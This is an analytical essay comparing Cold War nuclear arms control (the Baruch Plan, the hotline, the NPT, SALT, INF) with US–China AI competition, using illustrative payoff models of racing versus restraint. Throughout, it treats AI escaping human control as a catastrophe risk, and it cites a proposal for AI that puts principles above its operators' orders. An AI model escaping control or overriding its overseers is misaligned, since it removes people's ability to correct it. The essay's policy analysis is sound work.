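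The United States and the Soviet Union eventually agreed on a good deal of nuclear arms control, but slowly. Their first attempt, in 1946, was the most ambitious, and it failed completely. They agreed to set up a direct telegraph line between their capitals only in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had brought them close to war.

### The Baruch Plan

On June 14, 1946, ten months after Hiroshima, the financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan for international control of atomic energy to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. He first told the commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Carnegie Endowment, 2005).

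The plan grew out of a report that consultants, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, had written for the State Department. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), the consultants thought that inspections alone could not stop a country from building bombs. They wanted a UN authority to own every uranium mine and run every dangerous plant. The authority would spread the plants across several countries, so that no country would start with a monopoly if the scheme collapsed and governments seized the plants on their soil. The United States would hand over its bombs in stages.

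Baruch changed the terms in America's favour. Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, before the United States revealed anything comparable. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, objected that Washington was asking the Soviets to give up their only two bargaining advantages before it decided whether to go ahead with a deal. These were American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their uranium supplies.

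Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a plan that reversed the order. The United States would destroy its bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect, and each country would punish violators under its own laws. Each government asked the other to give up its main advantage first.

Soviet archives show that Moscow moved somewhat towards accepting inspection that autumn. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, a scientific adviser warned in October that his delegation appeared to oppose verification altogether, and in November Stalin approved a call for permanent inspection bodies. But Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko concluded forty years later that Stalin would never have given it up. The commission endorsed Baruch's proposals in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet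 Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because Moscow could veto it in the Security Council.

Zaidi and Dafoe think any one of several problems would have been enough to make the plan fail. They doubt that any inspections could have been informative enough for Washington without Moscow seeing them as a threat to its survival. Many American officials also saw no hurry, because they expected to keep their monopoly for years. In 1948 General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, compared Soviet and American industry to an oxcart and an automobile. The Soviets tested their first bomb in August 1949.

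Matthew Rendall, who co-wrote the paper on the risks of an AI race, emphasises disagreement about the danger. In *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, he writes that many scientists and politicians wanted international control, but Truman was only half persuaded and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people recognised the threat, governments had built their defences around the bomb and would have found it hard to give up. Rabitz, a political scientist at Vilnius University, argues more generally that uncertainty and unequal power prevent strong agreements while a technology is new, and that by the time those obstacles shrink, societies have come to depend on it.

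This explanation fits Truman better than Stalin. Stalin does not seem to have feared the bomb's destructive effects much, but he badly wanted to end the American monopoly, and a more frightening bomb might only have made him more eager to build his own. If a weapon is controllable, a leader who believes in its power has a reason to build it.

### Accidents and the spread of weapons

The first lasting agreements dealt with dangers that neither superpower wanted. The Soviet Union proposed safeguards against surprise attack in 1954, and experts from both sides met in Geneva in 1958 without reaching a conclusion. In 1962 both governments suggested better communication between leaders, but the Soviet Union would accept it only as part of a programme for complete disarmament, according to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*.

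The Cuban missile crisis that October changed this. Messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive while their forces stood ready for war. In December the United States proposed a direct link that the governments could adopt on its own, and they signed an agreement on June 20, 1963. Kennedy (1963) called it "limited but practical". The agreement limited no weapons, so neither side had anything to inspect. During the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, Washington used the link to keep Moscow from misreading the movements of the American fleet.

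The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 mostly limited countries that did not have nuclear weapons. China had tested a bomb in 1964, and American officials feared that many more countries would follow. Negotiations stalled for years because Moscow would not accept a possible NATO arrangement to share control of nuclear weapons with West Germany. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. The five recognised nuclear powers promised not to pass their weapons on and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but accepted no limit on their own arsenals.

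The forum post *You need to know about the Baruch Plan* calls the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, "much weaker" than the authority proposed in 1946. That weakness made the agency easier for the superpowers to accept, since the main burden fell on other countries. India, Israel and Pakistan stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons, and North Korea joined, then announced its withdrawal in 2003. But far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than American officials feared in the 1960s.

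The 1971 agreement on accidental war did not follow a particular crisis. It came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), where a special working group dealt with accidents while the main negotiators argued over missiles. The text is in U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*. Each side undertook to guard against accidental or unauthorised use of its weapons and to notify the other immediately of:

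- an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk starting a war;
- unidentified objects on its missile warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems, if they could create such a risk.

Each side would also announce in advance any missile launch that would go beyond its territory in the other's direction. The agreement does not provide for inspections, but it lists the events that require a call. Washington and Beijing have not yet publicly done this for their AI incident channel.

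Unauthorised use is the nuclear danger that most resembles loss of control, because a general who launches a missile without orders has taken it out of his government's control. But the missile would still be doing what the general wanted, so solving alignment would not prevent the unauthorised use of an AI system.

The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement came about because American and Soviet warships had been bumping into each other and pretending to attack. The United States proposed talks in March 1968, and Moscow accepted only in November 1970, seven months after a serious collision. The two navies then settled the terms in two nine-day sessions. *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* attributes this to practical discussions between naval staffs, away from politics.

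According to the Federation of American Scientists, the rules barred captains from simulating attacks on the other side's ships or shining lights on their bridges, and required them to use recognised signals when manoeuvring nearby. The navies reported incidents through their attachés and met every year to review them. By 1985 the US navy secretary, John Lehman, judged that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s.

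The agreement also held up under strain. After Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983, killing 269 people, the Soviet navy tried to interfere with American and Japanese recovery operations. The United States protested using the agreement's procedure, and the harassment stopped, according to Admiral Sylvester Foley, the American commander quoted in the Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016). Another American admiral found the Soviets very conciliatory at the next annual review.

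### Limits on strength

Agreement on the superpowers' own arsenals took longer. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected an American proposal to limit missile defences, and in 1968 the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed the talks. SALT began in November 1969 and produced two agreements in May 1972.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country only two small missile defence sites, later reduced to one. Both governments had come to see that an effective defence would prompt the other side to build more missiles to get through it. The SALT I Interim Agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. Each side checked the other's compliance by satellite and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide what they were meant to monitor.

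The freeze applied to launchers but not to warheads. Engineers had learned to fit several warheads on one missile, so both countries added thousands of warheads without breaking the agreement. *Cold War to Code War*, an essay by the AI-risk campaign group ControlAI, concedes that the SALT agreements did not fully succeed in reducing arsenals but credits them with preparing the way for later cuts.

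The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 was one of those later successes. The Soviet Union had begun deploying new missiles aimed at Western Europe in the 1970s. When the United States began deploying its own in response in late 1983, Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks. Four years later, the two countries agreed to ban all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. They destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles, and each side's inspectors spent years monitoring the gates of a factory in the other's country.

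Three conditions that had been missing in 1946 helped make such limits possible.

| Condition | 1946 | 1972 |
|---|---|---|
| Rough parity | Only the United States had the bomb | The Soviet Union had caught up in long-range missiles |
| A way to check | Foreign inspectors, whom Stalin would not have | Satellites |
| Mutual vulnerability | The Soviets could not strike American cities | Either side could destroy the other even after being attacked |

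The third condition probably mattered most. Zaidi and Dafoe note that the strategic value of nuclear weapons levels off once a country can reliably retaliate. A government with a thousand secure missiles gains little from another hundred, so it gives up little by agreeing not to build them.

Parity was a less strict requirement. Under the INF Treaty the Soviets destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the Americans, largely because Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to end an arms race his country could not afford. Verification is harder to do without. In 1972 the superpowers also signed a ban on biological weapons that did not provide for inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme.

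### Which agreements came first and which lasted

| Agreement | Main interest | Fate |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Avoiding accidental war | In force |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Keeping the bomb from others | Members made it permanent in 1995 |
| Accidental war, 1971 | Avoiding accidental war | Unlimited duration |
| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Avoiding accidental war | Navies still held reviews after 2020 |
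| SALT I, 1972 | Limiting strength | Expired in 1977 |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Limiting strength | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Limiting strength | The United States withdrew in 2019 |

The measures against accidents and proliferation mostly came earlier, and they have lasted longer. Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War* lists the hotline as still in force in January 2020 and adds that President Obama used it in 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin against using hackers to disrupt the American election. The U.S. and Russian navies missed their 2020 meeting only because of the pandemic.

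The order is less tidy than it looks in the table. Seven weeks after the hotline agreement, the superpowers and Britain signed a treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. This restricted their weapons programmes somewhat, though they could still test underground, and did. More importantly, the 1971 agreement came directly out of talks on limiting missiles. If the superpowers had refused to discuss their strength, their officials might not have met to discuss accidents.

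Work on preventing accidental war later helped arms control in turn. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, meant to prevent a war from starting by mistake. The American centre went on to run communication links for the INF Treaty and for START I, which cut long-range weapons, according to *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*.

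Judging agreements by how long they last also favors the hotline. Negotiators designed SALT I to expire after five years. The ABM Treaty lasted a respectable thirty years, and the INF Treaty eliminated a whole class of missiles before it collapsed. The hotline has outlasted them partly because it has never required either government to give up a weapon, so both have had little reason to leave it.

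Even though these measures required little of either side, the superpowers usually agreed to them only after a scare. Both wanted to avoid disaster throughout, yet they had discussed accidental war for eight years before the Cuban missile crisis, and Moscow left the American proposal on naval incidents unanswered for more than two years.

### The United States and China

Washington and Beijing have never agreed to limit their nuclear forces. China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, but it has consistently refused to join the United States and Russia in talks on strategic limits. In 2020 the first Trump administration pressed for three-way negotiations. Fu Cong, then head of arms control at China's Foreign Ministry, replied that Beijing would gladly take part if the United States reduced its arsenal to the size of China's.

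By most estimates China had about 600 warheads in 2025, while the American and Russian militaries each had well over 3,000. An equal limit set at the American and Russian level would let China build up, and one set at China's level would require cuts that neither Washington nor Moscow has considered. China has also relied on secrecy to protect its smaller force, so inspections have some of the drawbacks for it that Stalin saw in them. The gap may narrow because China's arsenal is growing quickly, but a government that expects to be stronger later has a reason to delay negotiations.

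In November 2023 the United States and China held their first formal dialogue on arms control in almost five years (The Spokesman-Review, *China suspends nuclear talks with the U.S. over Taiwan arms sales*). The Americans proposed ways to reduce risk, and in January a White House official was still urging Beijing to respond (*China says halted nuclear arms talks with US*). On July 17, 2024, China's Foreign Ministry announced that it would hold off on another round because the United States kept selling arms to Taiwan (Liang, 2024, *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales*). Washington accused China of following Russia's lead (DW, 2024, *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales*).

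Some nuclear restraint survived the suspension. In September China notified Washington before testing a long-range missile over the Pacific, and two months later Xi joined Biden in the Lima statement on human control. Beijing was evidently willing to reduce the risk of a mistake while refusing to discuss the size of its arsenal, much as Moscow had been in 1963.

Measures against accidents have been less secure between the United States and China than they were between the United States and the Soviet Union. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China cancelled several military meetings, including one on safety at sea. The following February, the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The Soviet navy, by contrast, kept using its agreement with the US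 Navy on safety at sea after a far worse incident in 1983. Beijing tends to make contact conditional on the other side's good behaviour, and it could cut off a channel for AI incidents for the same reason.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads, although Russia had suspended its participation in 2023. Trump has repeatedly said he wants China in any new agreement, and Beijing called that unreasonable in August 2025. China was not a party to New START, but it now faces two powers with larger arsenals that no treaty limits. That makes it harder to persuade Beijing to accept a cap of its own.

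At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi endorsed a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Arms control specialists normally use "strategic stability" to mean that neither side is tempted to strike first. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing*, finds that China meant something much broader, including respect for its "core interests", above all Taiwan. The White House also reported that the leaders agreed Iran must not have a nuclear weapon. None of the results Liu describes limits the United States' or China's own nuclear weapons.

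### Where the comparison fails

An American analyst in 1972 could count Soviet missile silos in a satellite photograph. AI "escapes easy counting", as Rendall and colleagues put it, and even the people who test a model often misjudge what it can do. Governments might agree to count large data centres, since these are visible from space. But this could repeat the mistake of SALT I, which counted launchers while the number of warheads grew. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms eventually to let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware, and a limit on data centres would then miss much of the AI development that mattered.

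Disarmament would also be harder to confirm for AI. INF inspectors could watch a crew crush or burn a missile and know it was gone. If a Chinese official watched an American company delete a model, the company could still have a copy on a hard drive elsewhere.

Governments also controlled and funded nuclear technology in its early decades, whereas private companies build most advanced AI, as Zaidi and Dafoe point out. Admirals could promise how their captains would behave because the captains took orders, but the White House would need a law to make the same promise about OpenAI. This is an obstacle but probably not a decisive one, since private companies run many nuclear power stations and international inspectors visit them.

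The most serious difference is the value of being ahead. Mutual vulnerability made missile limits acceptable because extra missiles eventually added little safety, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being useful. If a lead in AI could be decisive, the situation would be closer to that of 1946 than 1972, because a limit might deprive the leader of its chance of dominance and leave the follower permanently exposed.

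Hopes for a decisive lead can also be wrong. In 1945 the United States had the only atomic bombs, and its secretary of state, James Byrnes, at first expected them to help him in negotiations with Moscow. He found that they did not, and by December he had accepted a plan for international control.

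## How the incentives change if AI can be reliably controlled

Nuclear weapons have nearly always worked as their owners intended, so their history can't show how a rivalry changes when a dangerous technology becomes reliable. The simple model below shows how large a shared danger must be before two self-interested rival states hold back, and what they do when the danger shrinks. Its numbers are invented for illustration, and it doesn't predict what the United States and China will do.

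### Two states and one catastrophe

Each state either restrains its AI development or races. If both show restraint, each gets a payoff of 4. If only one races, it wins and gets 10, while the other gets −10. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so each state's expected payoff is 0.

Racing may also cause a catastrophe, such as an AI that nobody can control. In a catastrophe, both states lose 100 and neither gets the prize. The probability of a catastrophe is *q* if one state races and *p* if both do. If *q* is 6 percent, a sole racer's expected payoff is 0.94 × 10 − 0.06 × 100 = 3.4. The table gives the expected payoffs at three levels of danger.

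| | No danger (*q* = *p* = 0) | Moderate (*q* = 6%, *p* = 12%) | High (*q* = 30%, *p* = 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 4 each | 4 each | 4 each |
| Only one races: the racer | 10 | 3.4 | −23 |
| Only one races: the other state | −10 | −15.4 | −37 |
| Both race | 0 each | −12 each | −50 each |

At moderate danger, a state that expects its rival to show restraint does better by showing restraint too, with a payoff of 4 rather than 3.4. If it expects its rival to race, it does better by racing, with a payoff of −12 rather than −15.4. This is an assurance game, in which neither state wants to race alone but each will race if it expects the other to.

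Now suppose that alignment is solved and nothing else could cause a shared catastrophe. Racing yields 10 instead of 4 against a restrained rival, and 0 instead of −10 against a racing one. Each state therefore races whatever the other does, and both end up with 0 when they could have had 4. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The essay *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* attributes the same structure to the familiar argument that "if we don't build it, they will", which it disputes.

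When the danger is high, restraint is best even if the other country races, because −37 is less bad than −50. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, has this kind of situation in mind when he calls the contest a "suicide race". He says he has yet to hear an argument about beating China that makes sense if the race is suicidal. In the model, he is right if the danger is high enough. He also expects that both countries would keep building powerful AI tools they could control and would still deter each other much as they do now. That is less certain, because competition over controllable tools could itself be a prisoner's dilemma.

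A sole racer expects a payoff of 10(1 − *q*) − 100*q*, which simplifies to 10 − 110*q*. Restraint is the best answer to restraint only if this is no more than 4, so the dilemma becomes an assurance game once *q* reaches 6/110, or about 5.5 percent.

Restraint can therefore fail even if some danger remains. Suppose better safety research cuts *q* from 6 percent to 5 and *p* from 12 percent to 10. A state that races alone now expects a payoff of 4.5, so both states race and each expects −10. If both had been holding back before, the safety improvement makes them much worse off.

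The result is also the same whatever the catastrophe is. If every AI were perfectly obedient but racing itself carried a 6 percent chance of a war that reduced each state's payoff by 100, the numbers in the middle column would not change. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise finds that adding misuse, misalignment or the spread of dangerous AI to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. The incentives depend on how much danger would remain after alignment was solved. If misalignment accounted for half of the 6 percent and war for the other half, solving alignment would leave a 3 percent chance of war. The states would still share that danger, but it would be too small to stop them racing.

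The most doubtful of the invented numbers is the payoff of 0 that each state gets from a mutual race when AI is perfectly safe. It implies that both prefer mutual restraint, perhaps because a race is expensive and each fears losing it. But a race might also bring both countries new medicines and faster growth. If the payoff were 5 each, both would prefer racing to restraint, and they would have no reason to negotiate a slowdown.

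### How much trust restraint requires

In the assurance game, a state has to judge how likely its rival is to hold back. At moderate danger, a state that holds back gains only 0.6 if its rival does the same, and loses 3.4 if its rival races. Holding back is therefore the better choice only if the state is at least 85 percent sure that its rival will too. If the risks rose by a third, to 8 and 16 percent, it would need to be only 30 percent sure, so fear of a shared disaster partly makes up for a lack of trust.

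Katzke and Futerman make the best-known argument that the real contest is an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma, in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). They accept two assumptions common among people who favour racing: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. They argue that the same assumptions make a race extremely dangerous. An AI able to defeat any army would be just as threatening if it escaped control. An advance sudden enough to outpace every rival would also leave little time to work out how to control the AI. And a rival that saw the advance coming might attack to prevent it.

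Katzke and Futerman illustrate their argument with payoffs of 10 for each state if both hold back and 1 for each if both race. For the argument to work, a state that races alone must get 2 and the state it leaves behind 0, which means reading their table with the second player's payoff first. With those payoffs, holding back is the better choice for a state that is more than about 11 percent sure its rival will do the same. They therefore think verification could be far from perfect and still allow cooperation. But this conclusion depends on mutual restraint being much better than racing, and solving alignment would remove one of their main reasons for thinking it is.

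Verification is also harder in a prisoner's dilemma. In an assurance game, inspectors need only reassure two states that would rather not cheat. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state wants to cheat even if it is certain that the other is honest, so inspectors have to catch cheating early enough for the other side to respond. Suppose that when a state is caught in time, its rival joins the race and the cheat's expected payoff falls to 0. In the no-danger column, inspectors would then need at least a 60 percent chance of catching a cheat in time to make racing alone no better than restraint.

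### When the contest repeats

Rivals can sometimes escape a prisoner's dilemma when they play it repeatedly. Suppose the two states play the no-danger game every year, and each promises to restrain until the other races and then to race forever. A state that cheats gets 10 in the first year and 0 in every year after that, while one that keeps the agreement gets 4 a year. Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating if 4/(1 − *d*) is at least 10, where *d* is the discount factor, the value a state places on a payoff next year relative to the same payoff now. Any government with a discount factor of at least 0.6 therefore has a reason to keep the agreement.

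This doesn't work if one win settles the contest for good. A state with a decisive advantage would collect 10 every year, and the loser couldn't punish it. Patience would then make racing more attractive, because a patient government would value permanent dominance more.

In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that invest in AI over repeated rounds. The countries earn ordinary returns each round until artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly human-level AI, arrives at an unpredictable time and ends the game. Restraint can last if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and mutual restraint brings better ordinary returns than a mutual race. An agreement would therefore probably be weakest when both governments thought AGI was close.

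In their simpler one-shot model, a country can develop AI at a baseline speed or accelerate. Accelerating makes it more likely to finish first but imposes a shared cost on both countries. If finishing first is worth 20 more than finishing second, and a country at baseline speed has a 20 percent chance of beating one that accelerates, then accelerating alone raises a country's chance of finishing first from 50 to 80 percent. That is an expected gain of 6 before the shared cost. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the shared cost is below 6 and in a coordination game if it is above 6. The coordination game here has the same structure as an assurance game.

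Abraham and colleagues include misuse and instability between great powers in the shared cost, as well as AI that is unaligned or out of control, so solving alignment would lower the cost but might not bring it below 6. They also assume that the cost is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. As a result, a country's best response to racing in their model is always to race, and the model has no equivalent of the high-danger column above. Even their cooperative outcome is a slower race in which one country still builds AGI.

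### Safety research and hidden models

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. They think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. In the model, a safety threshold, which might represent the state of alignment research, rises at a steady rate. Whenever the more advanced firm goes beyond it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

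They find three regions, much like the columns in the table. When the risk is low, only racing is stable. When it is high, the stable arrangement is what they call pacing, in which firms that start level at the threshold advance only as fast as safety does. In between, either racing or pacing can be stable, depending on what the firms expect of each other. The low-risk region differs from a prisoner's dilemma in that both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together.

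Safety research encourages racing when it makes AI less dangerous at a given distance beyond the threshold, but it encourages pacing when it makes the threshold rise faster, because a firm that waits for safety then gives up less growth. A government that wanted to preserve restraint would therefore care about how quickly safety was improving, as well as how safe AI already was. But a leader that is already far enough beyond the threshold keeps racing, because it would give up too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

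Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a firm can develop a model internally for some time before its rival finds out, it can build a lead that the rival's response will not erase. Fudenberg and Koh find that, at intermediate levels of risk, pacing breaks down if this delay is too long. They suggest placing outside evaluators inside companies to shorten the delay. Between states, this would mean letting a rival learn about a company's unreleased models. Both governments would probably resist this more strongly if those models were reliable enough to use in a war.

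### The leader and the laggard

Rival states seldom have exactly equal AI capabilities. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) includes a capability gap in its model of a moratorium on superintelligence. In the model, a state that races gains speed by accepting a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it wins. A state that pauses doesn't take that risk but still has some chance of building superintelligence first.

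They find four possible situations. Both states may race, both may pause, or they may face an assurance game. In the fourth, which they call "Subversion", the leader pauses because it can probably win safely, while the laggard races because cutting corners is its only real chance of winning.

Their formulas illustrate the difference in a winner-takes-all contest with fairly little uncertainty about what building superintelligence requires. If the two states are level, each will pause if the other does, provided a catastrophe is at least about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. If one has enough of a lead to win 88 percent of the time when both make the same choice, it will match a pause even if a catastrophe does it no harm beyond the lost victory. The laggard will match a pause only if a catastrophe is at least about 3.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. A leader that wants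 a moratorium may therefore have to convince its rival of a greater danger than would persuade the leader itself.

Roussel and colleagues can't say much about solved alignment because racing in their model means giving up some safety for speed. If AI were perfectly safe at any speed, pausing and racing would be the same choice in the model, so the moratorium would have no purpose even though the states would still be rivals.

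Rendall and colleagues quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who argued instead in 2024 that the United States could "cash in" part of a healthy lead to get safety right. Washington could then negotiate from strength and oversee an international safety regime. The argument has some force, since a state that is far ahead can stay ahead despite a delay that would make it lose a close race.

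But Rendall and colleagues point out that Aschenbrenner assumed China would refrain from attacking while America pulled ahead, and would then either accept American terms or be overthrown without intolerable losses. He also assumed Washington would use its lead to work on safety, but Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration cares much about alignment. Keeping the lead would also be difficult. Katzke and Futerman argue that rivals would keep up if they could steal the research, and might resort to force if they couldn't.

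Solving alignment could remove the leader's selfish reason to accept a bargain with the laggard, which is fear of catastrophe. In the illustrative model, if there is no danger of catastrophe, a leader with a better than 70 percent chance of winning a mutual race expects more than 4 from racing, so it prefers that to mutual restraint. At moderate danger, even a state certain to win would expect only −3.2 from the race. With alignment solved, America would also no longer need its lead to make AI safe, and the remaining argument for the lead would be to prevent a Chinese victory.

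The size of the prize matters just as much. If winning were worth 5 and losing −5, each state would prefer restraint if the other showed it, even if the danger were only 1 percent. If the prize were below 4, neither state would want to race alone even with no danger, so solving alignment would still leave an assurance game. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by two of Rendall's co-authors, is among the works that question whether winning would give a state a decisive advantage. Persuading governments that it would not might do more for restraint than frightening them about misalignment, and the argument would still hold if alignment were solved.

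### Leaders who would rather gamble

So far we have assumed that losing the race is much less bad than a catastrophe, but some leaders might not see much difference. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that thinks a superintelligence it built would have a 10 percent chance of escaping. It also thinks that if it stops, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one and either lose control of it or dominate the United States. If the government considers all these disasters equally bad, it will build the superintelligence.

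Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, they warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if they thought the alternative was falling behind a rival.

This attitude changes the model's results. If losing the race is as bad as the catastrophe, with each counted as a loss of 100, a state that holds back while its rival races suffers the full loss. Racing gives it some chance of winning, so it races even if a mutual race has a 40 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. When the danger is moderate, a state can still do better by holding back if its rival does too, but it would now have to be about 99 percent sure that its rival will, up from 85 percent. Reassurance that the loser would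 survive and keep its political system could therefore help as much as better inspections. Such a promise would still be valuable if alignment were solved, though it would be harder to believe from a winner whose AI did whatever it was told.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma in which states value relative capability above safety, because defeat by a rival is an immediate threat and misalignment a distant one. In its formula, a state's security depends only on its own capability and its rival's. The conclusion that states will race follows almost directly from leaving out catastrophe. The formula may describe how some officials think, but it can't show that they would be right to race if they also cared about surviving.

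### Shared dangers that would remain

Rendall and colleagues name three dangers of an AI race: a rival might win it, it might cause a war, and people might lose control of AI. Solving alignment would remove most of the third danger but leave the other two. Of these, the danger of war is the better basis for cooperation, because neither side would want one. Each side fears defeat but hopes to defeat the other, so the danger of defeat gives both a reason to race as well as a reason to call the race off.

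#### Preventive war

A state that expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage might strike the rival's data centres first. Solving alignment could make this more likely, because the state would have to assume that the rival's AI would work as intended. Katzke and Futerman argue that a country could avoid such an attack only if its enemies didn't understand what it was building, didn't know about the project, or thought they might win themselves. They consider the first condition inconsistent with the case for racing, the second unlikely, and the third likely to produce a very close race.

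Rendall and colleagues are less sure that anyone would attack. Policymakers who don't take superintelligence seriously are unlikely to start a war over it, and a cyberattack might not stop the project. They also find it hard to imagine a government bombing a nuclear power over research that appears harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and they think an attack would be more likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself. A race might also worsen the dispute over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

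Racing could make war more likely even without a deliberate first strike. It would speed up the automation of weapons and leave both governments unsure which was stronger. One side might enter a crisis without knowing that the other had already hacked its systems, so both would expect to win. Reliable control of AI would not prevent these problems, because they come from the pace and secrecy of the competition.

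War is therefore the strongest replacement for loss of control as a reason for restraint. But an escaped AI would harm a racing state whatever its rival decided, whereas a preventive war happens only if the rival starts one, and a confident leader may think it can deter that. Belief in a decisive advantage makes an attack more likely, which favours restraint, but it also makes victory more valuable, which favours racing. In the model, doubling the prize from 10 to 20 raises the danger needed for restraint from 5.5 percent to about 13 percent.

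Fudenberg and Koh list Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang among writers who have outlined how threats to sabotage or destroy a rival's data centres might sustain US–China cooperation. Such threats would still work after alignment was solved, as long as each side could find the other's project in time and wreck it. But an agreement that relies on threats of attack could cause the war both sides want to avoid.

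#### Terrorism and cyberattacks

Washington and Beijing would both still want to keep AI away from terrorists, and obedient AI would make this more urgent. A race adds to the danger if companies rush to deploy powerful models before securing them against theft. But governments can reduce the danger without slowing their own AI development, for example by guarding the models or restricting access to pathogens. Fear of terrorism therefore gives them much more reason to make narrow agreements than to slow down.

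Cyberattacks divide the two governments more. Both would lose if criminals shut down hospitals or banks, and each could help the other find the culprits. But each also wants to be able to break into the other's networks. Controllable AI would make such attacks easier to plan and limit, so a government might want to restrict criminals' hacking tools while improving its own. The two could still keep an agreement against criminals. A general ban on AI-assisted hacking between the two states would be much closer to a prisoner's dilemma, and a violation might go unnoticed for months.

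#### A seizure of power at home

Katzke and Futerman warn that even a controlled superintelligence could destroy democracy in the country that built it. A coup normally needs the cooperation of soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse. Someone who commanded an obedient AI strong enough to defeat foreign armies would need far fewer human accomplices. Reliable control makes this danger worse, so Katzke and Futerman want an AI that would put moral or constitutional principles above its operators' orders, much as a soldier should refuse an illegal command.

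The Chinese Communist Party has its own reasons to fear a general or a company with an advanced AI system that reliably follows orders. The two governments could therefore share an interest in preventing a small group from taking control of advanced AI. Each would also have an interest in the other's safeguards, because anyone who seized power in either country might gain control of its nuclear weapons. Slower AI development would give both governments more time to build checks on the people who direct these systems.

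But the people negotiating the agreement might be the ones who gain power from the AI. A president who wanted to escape the courts, or a party leader who wanted to stop worrying about his colleagues, might see the danger as an opportunity. Each government can also build many of the safeguards at home without a treaty. An American official would be reluctant to let Chinese inspectors learn who could give orders to an American military AI, and Beijing would object at least as strongly to American inspectors. The shared interest is real but probably too weak to support much more than an exchange of general principles.

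### When only one side has solved alignment

The two states are unlikely to solve alignment at the same time. Suppose the United States solves it first, so that American racing adds no danger, while Chinese racing still carries a 6 percent chance of catastrophe. The United States now does better by racing, whatever China does. China can see this, so it races too, because it expects −6 in a mutual race and −10 if it holds back. Each state then expects −6, although before the breakthrough both might have been holding back and getting 4.

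One side's success in controlling AI can therefore destroy an agreement while much of the danger remains. China would stay out of the race only if it thought its own AI had a greater than 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, because racing would then be worse than certain defeat. In this example, Washington would gain by sharing its control method, since both countries would still race but each could expect a payoff of 0. However, sharing the method would also give China AI that its army could trust.

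The prospect of reliable control could weaken restraint even before anyone achieves it. Restraint in an assurance game depends on each state believing that the other is afraid to race. A country that had secretly solved alignment could keep warning about loss of control to encourage its rival to hold back while it prepared to race. Inspectors can't easily detect this, because counting chips doesn't show whether a laboratory's engineers still fear their own AI. Each government would therefore have to worry that the other no longer feared losing control.

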